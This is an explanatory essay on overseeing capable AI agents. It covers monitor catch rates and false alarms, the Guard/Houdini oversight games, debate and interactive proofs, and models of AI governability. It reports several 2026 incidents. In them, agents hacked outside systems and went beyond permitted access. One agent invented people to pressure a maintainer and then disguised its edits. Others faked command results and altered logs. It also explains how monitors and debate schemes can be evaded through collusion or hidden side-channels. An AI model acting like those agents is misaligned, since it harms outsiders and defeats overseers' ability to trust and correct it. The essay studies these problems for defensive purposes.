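When the chance of blindness is $b = 0.5$, the overseer catches the AI in only about 48% of cases after 60 attempts, and never in more than 50%, however many attempts the AI makes. Adding a second monitor that is equally poor but has unrelated blind spots raises the rate after 60 attempts to about 73%. A different kind of monitor therefore helps more than any number of extra checks by the first. Such a monitor may be hard to get, since developers often build their monitors from the same family of models as the agents.

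The number of attempts, or visible steps, needed to cause serious harm depends partly on the AI's skill. Mythos 5 decided to upload its malicious package around its sixtieth action and published it at about its 1,400th. In between, it tried a long series of email providers and looked for a phone number and money to pay for one. A monitor would have had well over a thousand actions in which to notice that something was wrong. A more capable agent might have needed far fewer, and the coding agent's hidden change takes only one. Greater capability can therefore help the AI both by making each step harder to recognise and by reducing the number of steps.

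### A thousand false alarms for each real one

The overseer also has to pick out the real alarm from the false ones. When the monitor wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless actions, the coding agent's reviewer had about 100 false alarms a week to sort through. If it wrongly flags 1% instead, the reviewer has to find the one harmful change among about 1,000 false alarms. At five minutes each, these take 83 hours a week to check, so the company needs two full-time reviewers for one agent.

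Repeated attempts by the AI help overseers less than the 95% figure above suggests, because that figure is only the chance that at least one of 60 harmful changes raises an alarm. Somebody still has to recognise the alarm as real. If the monitor flags each harmful change with a probability of 5%, about three real alarms are mixed in with the thousand false ones.

A second monitor can check the first one's alarms. If it also wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, and its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's, the thousand false alarms fall to ten. But if each monitor flags 90% of harmful actions, the pair pass only 81% of them on to a person. Each further stage reduces false alarms but also misses more harmful actions, because an attacker has to fool only one stage to keep an action from reaching a person.

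Anthropic's search of its own records shows how large these numbers get. After the incidents, it scanned about 481 million transcripts. The first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million, just under 2%. These were not strictly false alarms, since internet access is often harmless, but they still had to be reviewed. At thirty seconds each, people would have needed about 77,000 hours, so Claude read them instead. It found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about, which spanned seven runs, and no others of similar or worse severity. A search this large is practical only because an AI can do the reading, and in this case the AI was related to the models under suspicion.

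### Chess with a piece missing

Stronger chess players have long given weaker ones "odds" by starting without a piece, and such games show roughly how large a handicap makes up for a gap in skill. In 2016 Hikaru Nakamura, then one of the best players in the world, played four games against the engine Komodo, with 45 minutes for each side and 15 seconds added per move. Komodo began three of them behind by a pawn or by the difference between a rook and a knight, and all three were draws. In the fourth it had all its pieces but gave Nakamura four free opening moves, and it won that game and the match, 2½–1½. In 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon, a much weaker player than Nakamura, beat Komodo 5–1 in rapid games where it started without a knight.

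Neither man would have had much hope in a match with equal material. An extra knight more than made up for the engine's superiority over an ordinary grandmaster, while an extra pawn only brought one of the world's best players close to even. This is good evidence that a large enough material advantage can outweigh better calculation.

The handicap a person needs also depends on how the engine was trained. Developers of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, have since trained versions specifically for games at odds, and these have won blitz games against grandmasters from a knight down. An ordinary engine chooses moves that hold up against good replies, so it does little to tempt its opponent into mistakes. An engine trained from a losing position learns to create problems that a person is likely to get wrong, and this works better the less time the person has. Similarly, a handicap that is enough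 against a generally capable AI might fail against one whose training has rewarded it for outwitting weaker overseers.

Weaker opponents have beaten superhuman Go programs without being given a handicap. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and other researchers trained a program against a frozen copy of the Go engine KataGo until it won almost every game, although ordinary amateurs could beat the new program. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, used the weakness this training had exposed to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo.

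### How long operators took to notice in 2026

All of this assumes that somebody is watching. In 2026, AI companies and testers published several accounts of agents doing things nobody had asked for. The agents were mostly pursuing the tasks they had been given, so none of these cases involved a proven malicious AI in the sense used here, but they do show how quickly real operators notice unrequested actions.

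On 18 July a small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its job was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was a police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of this only when Anthropic told them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates that notice to 7 October, 81 days later. The police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. Fortune describes no attempt by the model to hide the tip from its operators. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of a sensitive form on a real website among four kinds of unintended action, all with minimal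 impact in the cases found so far.

The cyber-test incidents went unnoticed for longer. Anthropic found the first three, the earliest from April, on 24 July, three days after OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted it to look. Finding them among 141,006 stored runs took only a day. The search missed some runs that also had internet access, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, a break-in from January that had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had not noticed anything either. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package within about an hour, without anyone knowing that an AI was behind it.

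Nobody was watching the logs in real time in these cases, and Anthropic admits that doing so would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. Its September assessment states that Claude "never attempted to conceal evidence of its actions". When the company tested its newer monitors on the old transcripts, those that blocked actions live caught the behaviour reliably, but one group that reviewed the written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. That reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated and the actions as harmless. Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading, so an overseer can apparently be misled without any attempt to deceive it.

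In the UK AISI case, by contrast, an agent did hide things. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise across several models, with internet access deliberately switched on. In ten runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to Mythos 5, which was used in 43 of the runs. In the most serious, the agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

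This activity began on 25 July, and AISI didn't notice it until the 28th. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the exercise as it happened, but its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where a connection comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on a website. The team had stopped every run within an hour. The deception was aimed at the maintainer and other outsiders, and it failed against a careful human reader. It doesn't seem to have caused the delay at AISI. The institute adds that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

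The OpenAI incident involved the most concealment, and its timing is the least certain. The main attack on Hugging Face began on 8 July and peaked between the 11th and the 13th, but the activity leading up to it started in May, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The Decoder reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes most of the activity to an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release.

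METR and Redwood found that more than 7% of the transcripts they studied contained faked results, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The examples they saw were tests that were easy to notice. Agents also altered some logs they could reach, but the transcripts came from other records, and the investigators saw no successful change to those. Keeping the original records out of the agents' reach worked, at least for 7–13 July. The agents aimed nearly all of these efforts at the automatic scorer and rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

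It is unknown whether the faking delayed OpenAI's discovery. The agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards from the inquiry. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected that the investigators had no access to the model behind some 95% of the activity and had to use an implicated model to read the transcripts. The commenter argued that this method would have failed completely if the models really had been scheming together. Another commenter replied that OpenAI had twice let the investigators come back for more information. The objection still identifies a real weakness, because keeping transcripts does little to help overseers if no trustworthy reader examines them.

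### Oversight capacity and oversight demand

Chan and colleagues have useful terms for what went wrong. *Oversight demand* is the amount of oversight a process needs. *Oversight capacity* is an organisation's ability to supply it, which includes expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. The *oversight gap* is the difference between demand and the oversight the organisation actually achieves. Chan and colleagues write about AI research and development, but the terms fit any work by agents.

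A company may be able to oversee its agents but fail to do so, because it decides that oversight costs too much or neglects it. Anthropic had the transcripts of its April runs and a model that could search them, but it used neither until another company's accident prompted it to. The remedies since then have mostly used existing capacity, and none of the following required an overseer who could out-think the agent. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that recognises an attempt to probe or escape a test environment, blocks it before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and redesigned its tests. OpenAI says it now scrutinises its agents' reasoning and tool use more closely.

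Demand for oversight is growing, though, because automated researchers produce more code, experiments and decisions per hour than people do, and faster progress raises the stakes of each decision. Chan and colleagues also expect that some oversight capacity could disappear. A company that automates its research may employ fewer people who can check it, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge of the code that lets them spot mistakes. Automation could also free researchers to spend more time on oversight, or give them better tools, so it is unclear whether it will help or hurt oversight overall.

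*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, is more pessimistic. It argues that people stay competent to judge work by doing it, and that AI is taking over the work they would practise on. It cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors in around 55% of cases when an automated aid was wrong, even though the information they needed to catch the mistake was in front of them. These studies support the claim that people rely too heavily on a system that is usually right. The article's claim that reviewers gradually lose their skill is plausible, but it offers no measurements of this for people who oversee AI. It proposes regular practice without the system, as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot.

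Chan and colleagues suggest that companies measure whether this is happening by recording how researchers divide their time, what permissions AI systems hold, and how often an AI subverts oversight, and by running retrospective studies of how well their oversight worked. They rate the retrospective studies as the most laborious of these measures, and note that little data exists on how often errors introduced by AI escape human review.

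## Modelling oversight as a contest with a capability gap

Companies have little data on how often harmful work gets past them, so researchers who want to measure the capability gap have turned to games. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, set language models against one another as overseer and deceiver and measured how often each side won. They wanted a failure rate for AI oversight, which had none comparable to those used for other dangerous technologies. American regulators, for example, require civilian aircraft to stay below one fatality per 100,000 flight hours and nuclear reactors below one damaged core per 10,000 years of operation.

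### Two ratings for each model

The researchers call the overseer the Guard and the AI it oversees Houdini. They borrow the Elo rating from chess, a score of playing strength in which the difference between two players predicts how often each wins. If the Guard's rating is $E_G$ and Houdini's is $E_H$, the Guard wins with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

When the ratings are equal, the Guard wins half the time. It wins 24% of the time when it is 200 points behind and 9% when it is 400 behind, because every 400 points it falls behind multiplies the odds against it by ten.

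Each model has two chess-style ratings, one for catching (as Guard) and one for hiding (as Houdini), because a model may be better at one than the other. Up to 14 models played both roles against each other, and the researchers chose the ratings that best predicted the results.

They then compared these game ratings with a measure of general ability. For this they used scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. They expected a curve with three parts. A model that is too weak to follow the rules gains nothing from being slightly less weak, so the curve starts flat. It then rises as ability begins to pay off, and goes flat again once the model plays as well as the game allows. If $g$ is general ability, the rating in the game is

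$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_{\text{low}} & \text{if } g \le g_1 \\ E_{\text{low}} + \alpha\,(g - g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_{\text{high}} & \text{if } g \ge g_2. \end{cases}$$

The slope $\alpha$ is the number of points in the game that one point of general ability buys.

The first test of this model used a children's counting game. Two players take turns counting upwards by one to four numbers, and whoever says "21" wins. The models wrote programs to play it, and all three parts of the curve appeared. The strongest models always won when they went first, because they had found the first player's winning strategy. Once the first player uses that strategy, more intelligence cannot help the second player. Concealment could have a similar ceiling, a possibility left out of the argument that a better reasoner always gets through, but nobody knows where it would lie or which side it would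 favour.

### Four games

In Mafia, one of six players is secretly a killer who removes a villager each night. The villagers are the Guards, and each day they vote on whom to expel. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a Guard that has not seen the source material picks the winner. In Backdoor Code, Houdini alters a working program so that it fails on one chosen input, and the Guard judges whether the program contains a backdoor. In Wargames, a fictional company's AI tries to escape while a monitor tries to contain it. Each simulated month, both sides submit five actions to a third model, the narrator, which decides what happens and who wins in the end.

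The abstract of *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* as published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS estimates how often oversight succeeds when Houdini has 400 points more general ability than the first Guard. The estimates allow for a chain of intermediate models, each checking the next, with whatever number of steps works best, even if that is a single direct check:

| Game | Guard's rating as general ability rises | Houdini's rating as general ability rises | Estimated success at a 400-point gap, with the best number of steps |
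|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises steeply | Rises less steeply | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Stays roughly level | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Starts higher, rises more slowly | Starts lower, rises faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises clearly | Rises less, with more scatter | 9.4% |

The 51.7% for Debate stands out from the other results but is barely better than guessing, because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. In the other three games, a player who acts at random almost never wins. A shorter post, also titled *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, reports that success falls to nearly zero once the gap reaches about 1,000 points, although in Debate it can only fall to about 50%.

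All four percentages are extrapolations. The models in the study had Chatbot Arena scores from 1,103 to 1,377, so the largest gap between any two was 274 points. To estimate results at a gap of 400 points, the researchers extended their fitted lines and assumed that neither side's curve had flattened.

The slopes are closer to the observed results. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, general ability improved the Guard's play more than Houdini's. The paper describes this as promising for oversight, but the benefit depends on the overseer improving too. If an AI monitor and the agent it watches both gain 100 points of general ability, the monitor's play improves more. A human reviewer whose ability stays the same gets no such benefit, and Houdini's slope alone determines how fast the reviewer's odds worsen as the AI improves.

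Backdoor Code is the game most like the coding agent's hidden change, and in it Houdini's slope was steeper than the Guard's. The researchers warn that a future model could therefore be better at planting backdoors than at finding them. Houdini had up to five tries to produce a working backdoor, and lost if none worked. The slope is less worrying than it sounds because, over this range, more capable models produced more working backdoors, but each was no more likely to get past the Guard than a weaker model's.

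### When each checked model checks the next

An overseer may be able to oversee a much stronger AI indirectly, through *nested oversight*. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one, and so on up to the target AI. The capability gap at each step is smaller than it would be with direct oversight, but every step has to succeed.

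Engels and colleagues work out when this is worthwhile. Let $G$ be the gap in general ability between the first Guard and the final Houdini, and $D$ the gap between their ratings in the game. If both slopes equal 1 and $n$ equal steps divide the general gap, the chance that all of them succeed is

$$p(n) = \left(1 + 10^{(D - G + G/n)/400}\right)^{-n}.$$

The term $D - G$ is the lead Houdini would have over a Guard of the same general ability. If it is negative, the game favours the Guard. The term $G/n$ is the extra ability Houdini has at each step.

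Suppose Houdini is 800 points above the first Guard in general ability but only 200 points ahead in the game, so that a Guard as capable as Houdini would lead by 600. With a single step, the first Guard wins 24% of the time. With two steps, each Guard faces a Houdini only 400 points above it in general ability, so it leads by 200 in the game and wins 76% of the time. The chance of winning both steps is 58%. With four steps, each Guard leads by 400 and wins 91% of the time, for an overall chance of 68%. Further steps do not help, because each adds another chance to fail, and by eight steps the overall chance has fallen to about 65%.

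Now suppose the general gap is only 400 but the gap in the game is 600, so Houdini leads by 200 even when the two are equally capable. Oversight in one step succeeds 3% of the time. With two steps, both succeed less than 1% of the time, because the Guard is still 400 points behind at each step.

The overseer does far better in the first case, although the AI it faces is twice as far ahead in general ability. The outcome depends most on which side has the advantage when both are equally capable. If neither does, nesting doesn't help. With both gaps at 400, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps about 6%. When the game favours the AI, operators would therefore gain more from restricting what the AI can do or giving the overseer better records than from adding more steps.

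The calculation treats the steps as independent, but the experiments tested only single steps. If one model in the chain helps the next one cheat, the later checks may be worthless. The theory also requires that the stronger model be safe to rely on once the overseer wins a step, and none of the four games tests for that. In Backdoor Code, the Guard wins by catching the other model planting a backdoor, which is not a good reason to put that model in charge of the next check.

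### A half-life for control

Developers who keep building stronger models have to pass the test repeatedly. If they face it at regular intervals of length $\tau$, and each time have the same chance $p$ of losing control permanently, the time by which they are as likely as not to have lost it is

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln(1/2)}{\ln(1 - p)}\,\tau.$$

Suppose operators introduce a more capable model every six months, each with a 10% chance of permanent loss. The half-life is about 6.6 rounds, or a little over three years. Cutting the risk to 1% per round extends it to about 34 years. Waiting twice as long between models doubles the half-life if the risk per round stays the same.

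Engels and colleagues call $p$ the "Compton constant". According to an apocryphal story, the physicist Arthur Compton accepted the first nuclear test after estimating that its chance of igniting the atmosphere was less than three in 100,000. The formula treats $p$ as constant, but in their games the chance of failure grows with the gap. If AI systems pull further ahead of their first overseers with every round, control would last less time than the half-life suggests.

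### What the games leave out

The models in these games were deceptive because their prompts told them to be. Engels and colleagues say that training models to behave adversarially would be more realistic, but they could not do this for the many proprietary models in their study. The choice of prompt also affects scores. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025) ranks models by how well they deceive in a smaller version of Mafia. When the researchers replaced the prompts, the new scores correlated only moderately with the old ones, at about 0.5. A Houdini rating therefore partly measures how well a model responds to one set of instructions. A model rewarded during training for deceiving overseers might score much higher.

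The games are also simple. The Guard in Backdoor Code gets one program and knows what to look for, whereas the coding agent's overseer has 100,000 actions to search. In Wargames, the narrator, Gemini 2.0 Flash, decides whether an escape works, so a winning plan only has to seem plausible to one language model. Chatbot Arena measures which answers people prefer, which is not quite the same as intelligence. Engels and colleagues suggest this explains why some models did worse at the counting game than their scores predicted.

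The most serious omission for human operators is that no human has a rating on the scale. People vote in Chatbot Arena but do not compete in it, and no human played Guard, so we can't tell from this work whether a human code reviewer is 400 points behind a current agent or ahead of it. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao and Vats, 2026) did include human games, comparing 35 games of Mafia played by GPT-4o agents with 28 played by people. An automated detector was worse at identifying the mafia among the AI players, which Kao and Vats take as evidence that the agents deceived more effectively. But the agents may all have written in much the same way, which would also make the mafia harder to identify.

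*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), a study of how safety risks change with scale, still cites Engels and colleagues for the finding that oversight succeeds less often as the capability gap grows. The games support that general trend, but they don't justify applying the 13.5% figure, or any of the others, to a real company and its agents.

### When AI labour does the overseeing

Engels and colleagues fix the capability gap in advance and ask which side wins. But AI systems now help build both the next generation of AI and the monitors that check it, so the outcome of today's contest affects how strong each side will be in the next. In 2026, David Johnston modelled this feedback for the research group EleutherAI in *Dynamical models of AI governability*.

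The model divides the AI labour that goes into building new AI into a cooperative pool and an uncooperative one. Work counts as uncooperative if a thorough later audit would flag it and if it tends to produce the same behaviour in future systems. This is broader than malicious AI, since the behaviour need not involve any attempt to hide. The uncooperative pool grows in two ways. Cooperative AI and people produce some uncooperative AI by accident, which Johnston calls *leakage*, and uncooperative AI reproduces itself. Operators can intercept only misbehaviour that they have both found and learned to fix. If $f$ is the share they can intercept, $L$ the leakage, $q$ the uncooperative share of AI labour and $k$ its rate of self-propagation relative to cooperative work, then new uncooperative labour appears in proportion to

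$$(1 - f)(L + kq).$$

The share that operators can find is $m/(m+e)$, where $m$ is monitoring and $e$ is evasion. People and cooperative AI add to $m$. Uncooperative AI adds to $e$, and so does growth in automation, because larger and more complex systems are harder to observe even if nothing in them is hiding.

Johnston starts from published misbehaviour rates of about 2.5% and assumes that developers see half of all misbehaviour, so the true rate begins at 5%. In his central case, it rises to about 25% and stays there. He treats any rate above 10% as high risk, and the rate passes that level about 1.4 years after AI starts contributing as much to AI development as people do. When he varied the uncertain inputs, the rate stayed below 10% in 35% of the simulations.

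The central case would stay below the line with about three times as much monitoring, or if known problems were fixed about six times as fast. Faster fixing has sharply diminishing returns, though, because even instant repairs fix only the problems that have been found. In this model, the outcome depends more on how much misbehaviour developers produce by accident (leakage) and whether it spreads (self-propagation) than on how well uncooperative AI evades monitors.

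In Johnston's model, a sudden rise in misbehaviour might be easier to catch than a gradual one, because a new uncooperative AI has to do some work before it can weaken the monitors. The rise should be briefly visible before evasion catches up, whereas a slow rise may never produce such a signal. For every simulated future that ended well, Johnston found one that ended badly in which the *observed* rate of misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the rate in the good one throughout. The observed rate still helps predict the outcome. The chance of a good outcome is 35% overall, but it rises to 60% if the observed rate is no higher than today's when AI contributes as much to AI development as people do, and falls to 29% if the rate is higher.

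Johnston puts little weight on the model's outputs, including the 25%, as predictions. In a companion post, *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control*, he notes that raising self-propagation by just 3–4% turns the central case into complete takeover. There is almost no data on the self-propagation rate, because misbehaviour today hardly spreads from one system to the next. The model treats all current misbehaviour as if it did spread. If only a tenth does, the uncooperative share ends up at around 1.5%. The model also assumes that innocent work is never corrected, so it leaves out false alarms, which take up much of a real reviewer's time.

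The post also discusses what Johnston calls patient defection, which is close to the treacherous turn: an AI behaves well almost all the time while waiting for a rare, valuable opportunity. He argues that as long as such systems are a small minority, they would struggle to stop monitoring from improving, because an AI that can sabotage only one in 50 pieces of research will probably not prevent a discovery. But he assumes that developers start from a good position, and offers no way to confirm this.

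A more abstract model of the same race, *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), gives oversight research a constant share of AI labour. It suggests that, besides the size of this share, developers would need to know how much progress in oversight extra labour produces and how quickly the remaining problems get harder. Neither of the last two has a measured value.

### Monitors that missed what a short program caught

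In these models, more ability or labour improves the overseer's performance. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, tested nine language models as monitors and found that their failures had a cause other than a lack of ability or labour.

Each monitor read a session from an AI service with many customers. A user asked for personal information, the AI replied, and the monitor had to decide whether the reply leaked another customer's data. Xu scored the monitors by averaging their accuracy on clean sessions with their accuracy on leaking ones, so a monitor that always gave the same answer would score 50%.

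In some leaks, the AI gave the user another customer's perfectly plausible value, such as a different delivery address. Nothing in the transcript distinguished these replies from correct ones, and all nine monitors scored about 50%. No monitor could have done better. Xu uses a standard result from statistics to show that the accuracy of any monitor reading a single record is at most

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\text{TV},$$

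where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 if clean and leaking records look the same to 1 if they never overlap. The limit applies however capable the monitor is. In the terms of Engels and colleagues, it caps the Guard's curve, and only showing the Guard something else can raise the cap.

In the most obvious leaks, the value was the wrong kind for the field, such as the blood type "O+" given as a delivery address. A 20-line program that checked whether the value belonged in the field caught all of these with no false alarms. The nine models averaged 60.9%, and the best reached 70%. Xu found no correlation between the models' scores and their general capability, but a sample of nine could have revealed only a strong one.

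Xu then added an instruction to check whether the value was of the right kind. Among the seven models tested both ways, average accuracy rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of the gap to a perfect score. The models could spot the mismatch but had not known to look for it. The remaining 16-point gap is unexplained, though more capable models might close part of it.

For the plausible leaks, the monitors needed more evidence. Xu gave them a second run of the same request with another customer's data changed, and a rule to block the reply if the stated value differed between the runs. Accuracy rose from 50% to 90%. Without the rule, the second run raised it only to about 66%, and asking the models to imagine a second run didn't improve it at all. An operator who can rerun an AI therefore has evidence that reasoning about the first run can't supply, but the monitor still needs a rule for what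 to compare.

The method is weak when a leak can appear outside the requested field. Monitors told to compare only that field caught 1.4% of the leaks elsewhere. When told to block a reply if anything had changed, they caught 90% of those leaks but also blocked 76% of the clean sessions. No adversary produced the leaks in these tests. A malicious AI that knew which field the monitor compared could use another one, and the overseer would again have to predict its move.

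This may be why Xu's result differs from METR's finding that detection depended on how strong the agent was relative to the monitor. METR's agents were pursuing a hidden task, so a stronger agent could make its behaviour harder to recognise, whereas Xu's leaks stayed the same whichever model was monitoring. Older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, also did most of the monitoring in Xu's tests, so the results might not hold for current ones.

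Capability can also matter after a monitor has issued a warning. Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out Loud*, had AI agents negotiate over a used car. The seller knew the transmission was failing and had instructions not to reveal it. A very small model read the seller's private reasoning and warned the buyer whenever the seller concealed something. It did this even when the seller was roughly a hundred times its size, and its warnings made buyers more likely to walk away. But less capable buyers often could not turn a warning into a fair counter-offer, and some accepted a bad deal despite being warned.

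## What a weaker checker can verify in theory

Xu's monitors went from guessing to 90% accuracy when they could compare two runs, even though they were no more capable than before. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems need, has exact results about this kind of help. Some of these results hold even if the party being checked has unlimited computing power, so they directly test Yampolskiy's principle that less advanced agents cannot monitor more advanced ones.

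### Checking an answer and finding one

Someone factoring 8,051 by hand can try dividing it by each prime in turn and will succeed at the 23rd, which is 83. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes only one multiplication. The difference in effort grows quickly with the length of the number. For RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to code-breakers, a laptop can check proposed factors in a fraction of a second, but finding them is famously hard.

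P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in *polynomial time*, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) compares the two classes to two levels of difficulty in supervising AI. P corresponds to tasks that people can demonstrate themselves, and NP to tasks where they can only judge the result, such as making an oddly shaped robot do a backflip.

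Not every true claim has a short proof that can be checked. A completed Sudoku grid proves that the puzzle has a solution, but if a puzzle has no solution, there is usually no proof that short. Similarly, one failed test proves that the coding agent's change is faulty, but the company wants to know that the change has no hidden faults, which no single test can show.

### Questioning a prover that may lie

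A weak checker can verify more by asking questions. In an *interactive proof*, a limited *verifier* questions a powerful but untrusted *prover* that tries to convince it of a claim. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but any prover will almost certainly fail to convince it of a false one.

A colour-blind person can act as the verifier with two balls that look identical to them. A friend claims that one is red and the other green. The verifier holds a ball in each hand, puts both hands behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the balls, and then shows them again and asks whether they swapped. If the colours differ, the friend gets it right every time. If they are the same, the friend can only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is

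$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} \approx \text{one in a million}.$$

The verifier learns something they cannot see, and greater intelligence would not help the friend cheat. The verifier has to keep the coin hidden, because the test fails if the friend can see it.

The central theorem about interactive proofs, IP = PSPACE, is that two classes of problems are the same. IP is the class of problems whose answers a polynomial-time verifier can check by questioning a prover. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. So even if a computer with modest memory would have to run for longer than the age of the universe to settle a question, a verifier with modest time could still check the answer by questioning a prover that had found it.

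The proof works by making the prover restate its claims as polynomials, which are formulas built from addition and multiplication. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if the prover supplies a wrong line and the verifier picks one of a million points at random, the wrong line will almost certainly differ from the right one there. The prover then has to defend a false value at that point with another wrong formula, and this repeats until the verifier reaches a value it can calculate itself.

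This protection holds however large the capability gap is, so Yampolskiy's principle fails for problems of this kind. The result doesn't conflict with the undecidability of the halting problem, because it covers only computations with limited memory.

However, the question has to be mathematically exact. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that IP = PSPACE fails when a computation can consult a black box, such as a person's judgement. The verifier needs a formula for every step, and nobody has one for whether a contract clause is fair. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, explain why no method with a single prover can cover every task of this kind. If the result depends on thousands of human judgements and a mistake in any one would change it, the verifier has to check them all.

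### Two AIs arguing before a weaker judge

Irving and colleagues proposed adding a second prover. In *debate*, two AIs answer a question and take turns making short statements before a human judge picks the winner. Only one AI can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

One of their examples is a debate about how many primes there are up to some number. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven up to 16, when there are really six. Bob challenges her, so she has to split the range in half and give a count for each part. She claims four for 1–8, which is right, and three for 9–16, which is wrong. Bob points to 9–16, and she claims one for 9–12 and two for 13–16. Bob points to 13–16, and she claims one each for 13–14 and 15–16. Bob points to 15–16, so Alice has to pick one of those two numbers and claim it is prime.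 The judge only has to add small numbers and check whether the number she picked is prime. Each round halves the range, so about 20 rounds would be enough for a million numbers.

With perfect play, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, and this remains true when some steps depend on human judgement. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little the judge has to read. Alice writes out the result of every step of a computation, and Bob points to one he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, Alice's result at that step and the two earlier results it came from. For a computation with $s$ steps, this takes at most

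$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps.

These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Chen and colleagues add that the two AIs must be equally able and have an incentive to oppose each other, and that one of them must be truthful. If two copies of a malicious AI cooperated, they would defeat the scheme. Actual models are also far from perfect play. Engels and colleagues estimated that a judge 400 points behind a deceptive debater would do barely better than a coin toss.

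A malicious AI could win a debate honestly on the question the judge asked while using it to influence what the judge believes about something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can choose among acceptable statements so that the transcript also conveys information about something the judge never asked about. Each choice can have too little effect to change who wins, but the information adds up over many rounds.

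### A false argument whose flaw nobody can find

In the debate about primes, Bob knew the correct count for every range. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that when the honest side lacked this kind of knowledge, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They found this while running debates between people, and they call it the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

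They illustrate it with the number RSA-2048. A quick test can show that the number has factors without revealing what they are. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some value $X$ and none above $X$, and therefore none at all. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but cannot tell which without information about the factors. If the debaters keep splitting the ranges, the honest one will almost always end up challenging a range that contains no factor.

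To the judge, this looks much like a debate about a sound argument. In both, one side claims every step holds, the other claims there is a mistake somewhere, and each step the judge checks looks fine. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong, checking ten at random will find it only 1% of the time. Barnes and Christiano think the honest side could probably win the factoring debate anyway, by persuading the judge that errors in the other side's argument would be unusually hard to find. But they saw no reliable way to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones in the physics questions they studied.

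Researchers have concluded that debaters with limited computing power can establish little more than they could fully prove with that power. Experts often have good reason to believe things they can't prove in full. A doctor who has seen thousands of patients may have good reason to be 90% confident in a diagnosis, but be unable to give an argument in which a layperson could verify every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* also points out that an argument people can judge may be far too long for an AI to write out, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

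### Two replies and what they cost

*Doubly-efficient debate*, from a 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, avoids the problem by having the AI that defends an answer write out the whole argument instead of splitting claims. A person could judge each step, and the opposing AI points to one of them. An honest debater then needs only a realistic amount of computing, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument gets. When those judgements are uncertain, the proof also requires that small changes in them have only a limited effect on the result.

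The drawback is that the AI has to write everything out. A coding agent, for example, would have to explain how and why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance.

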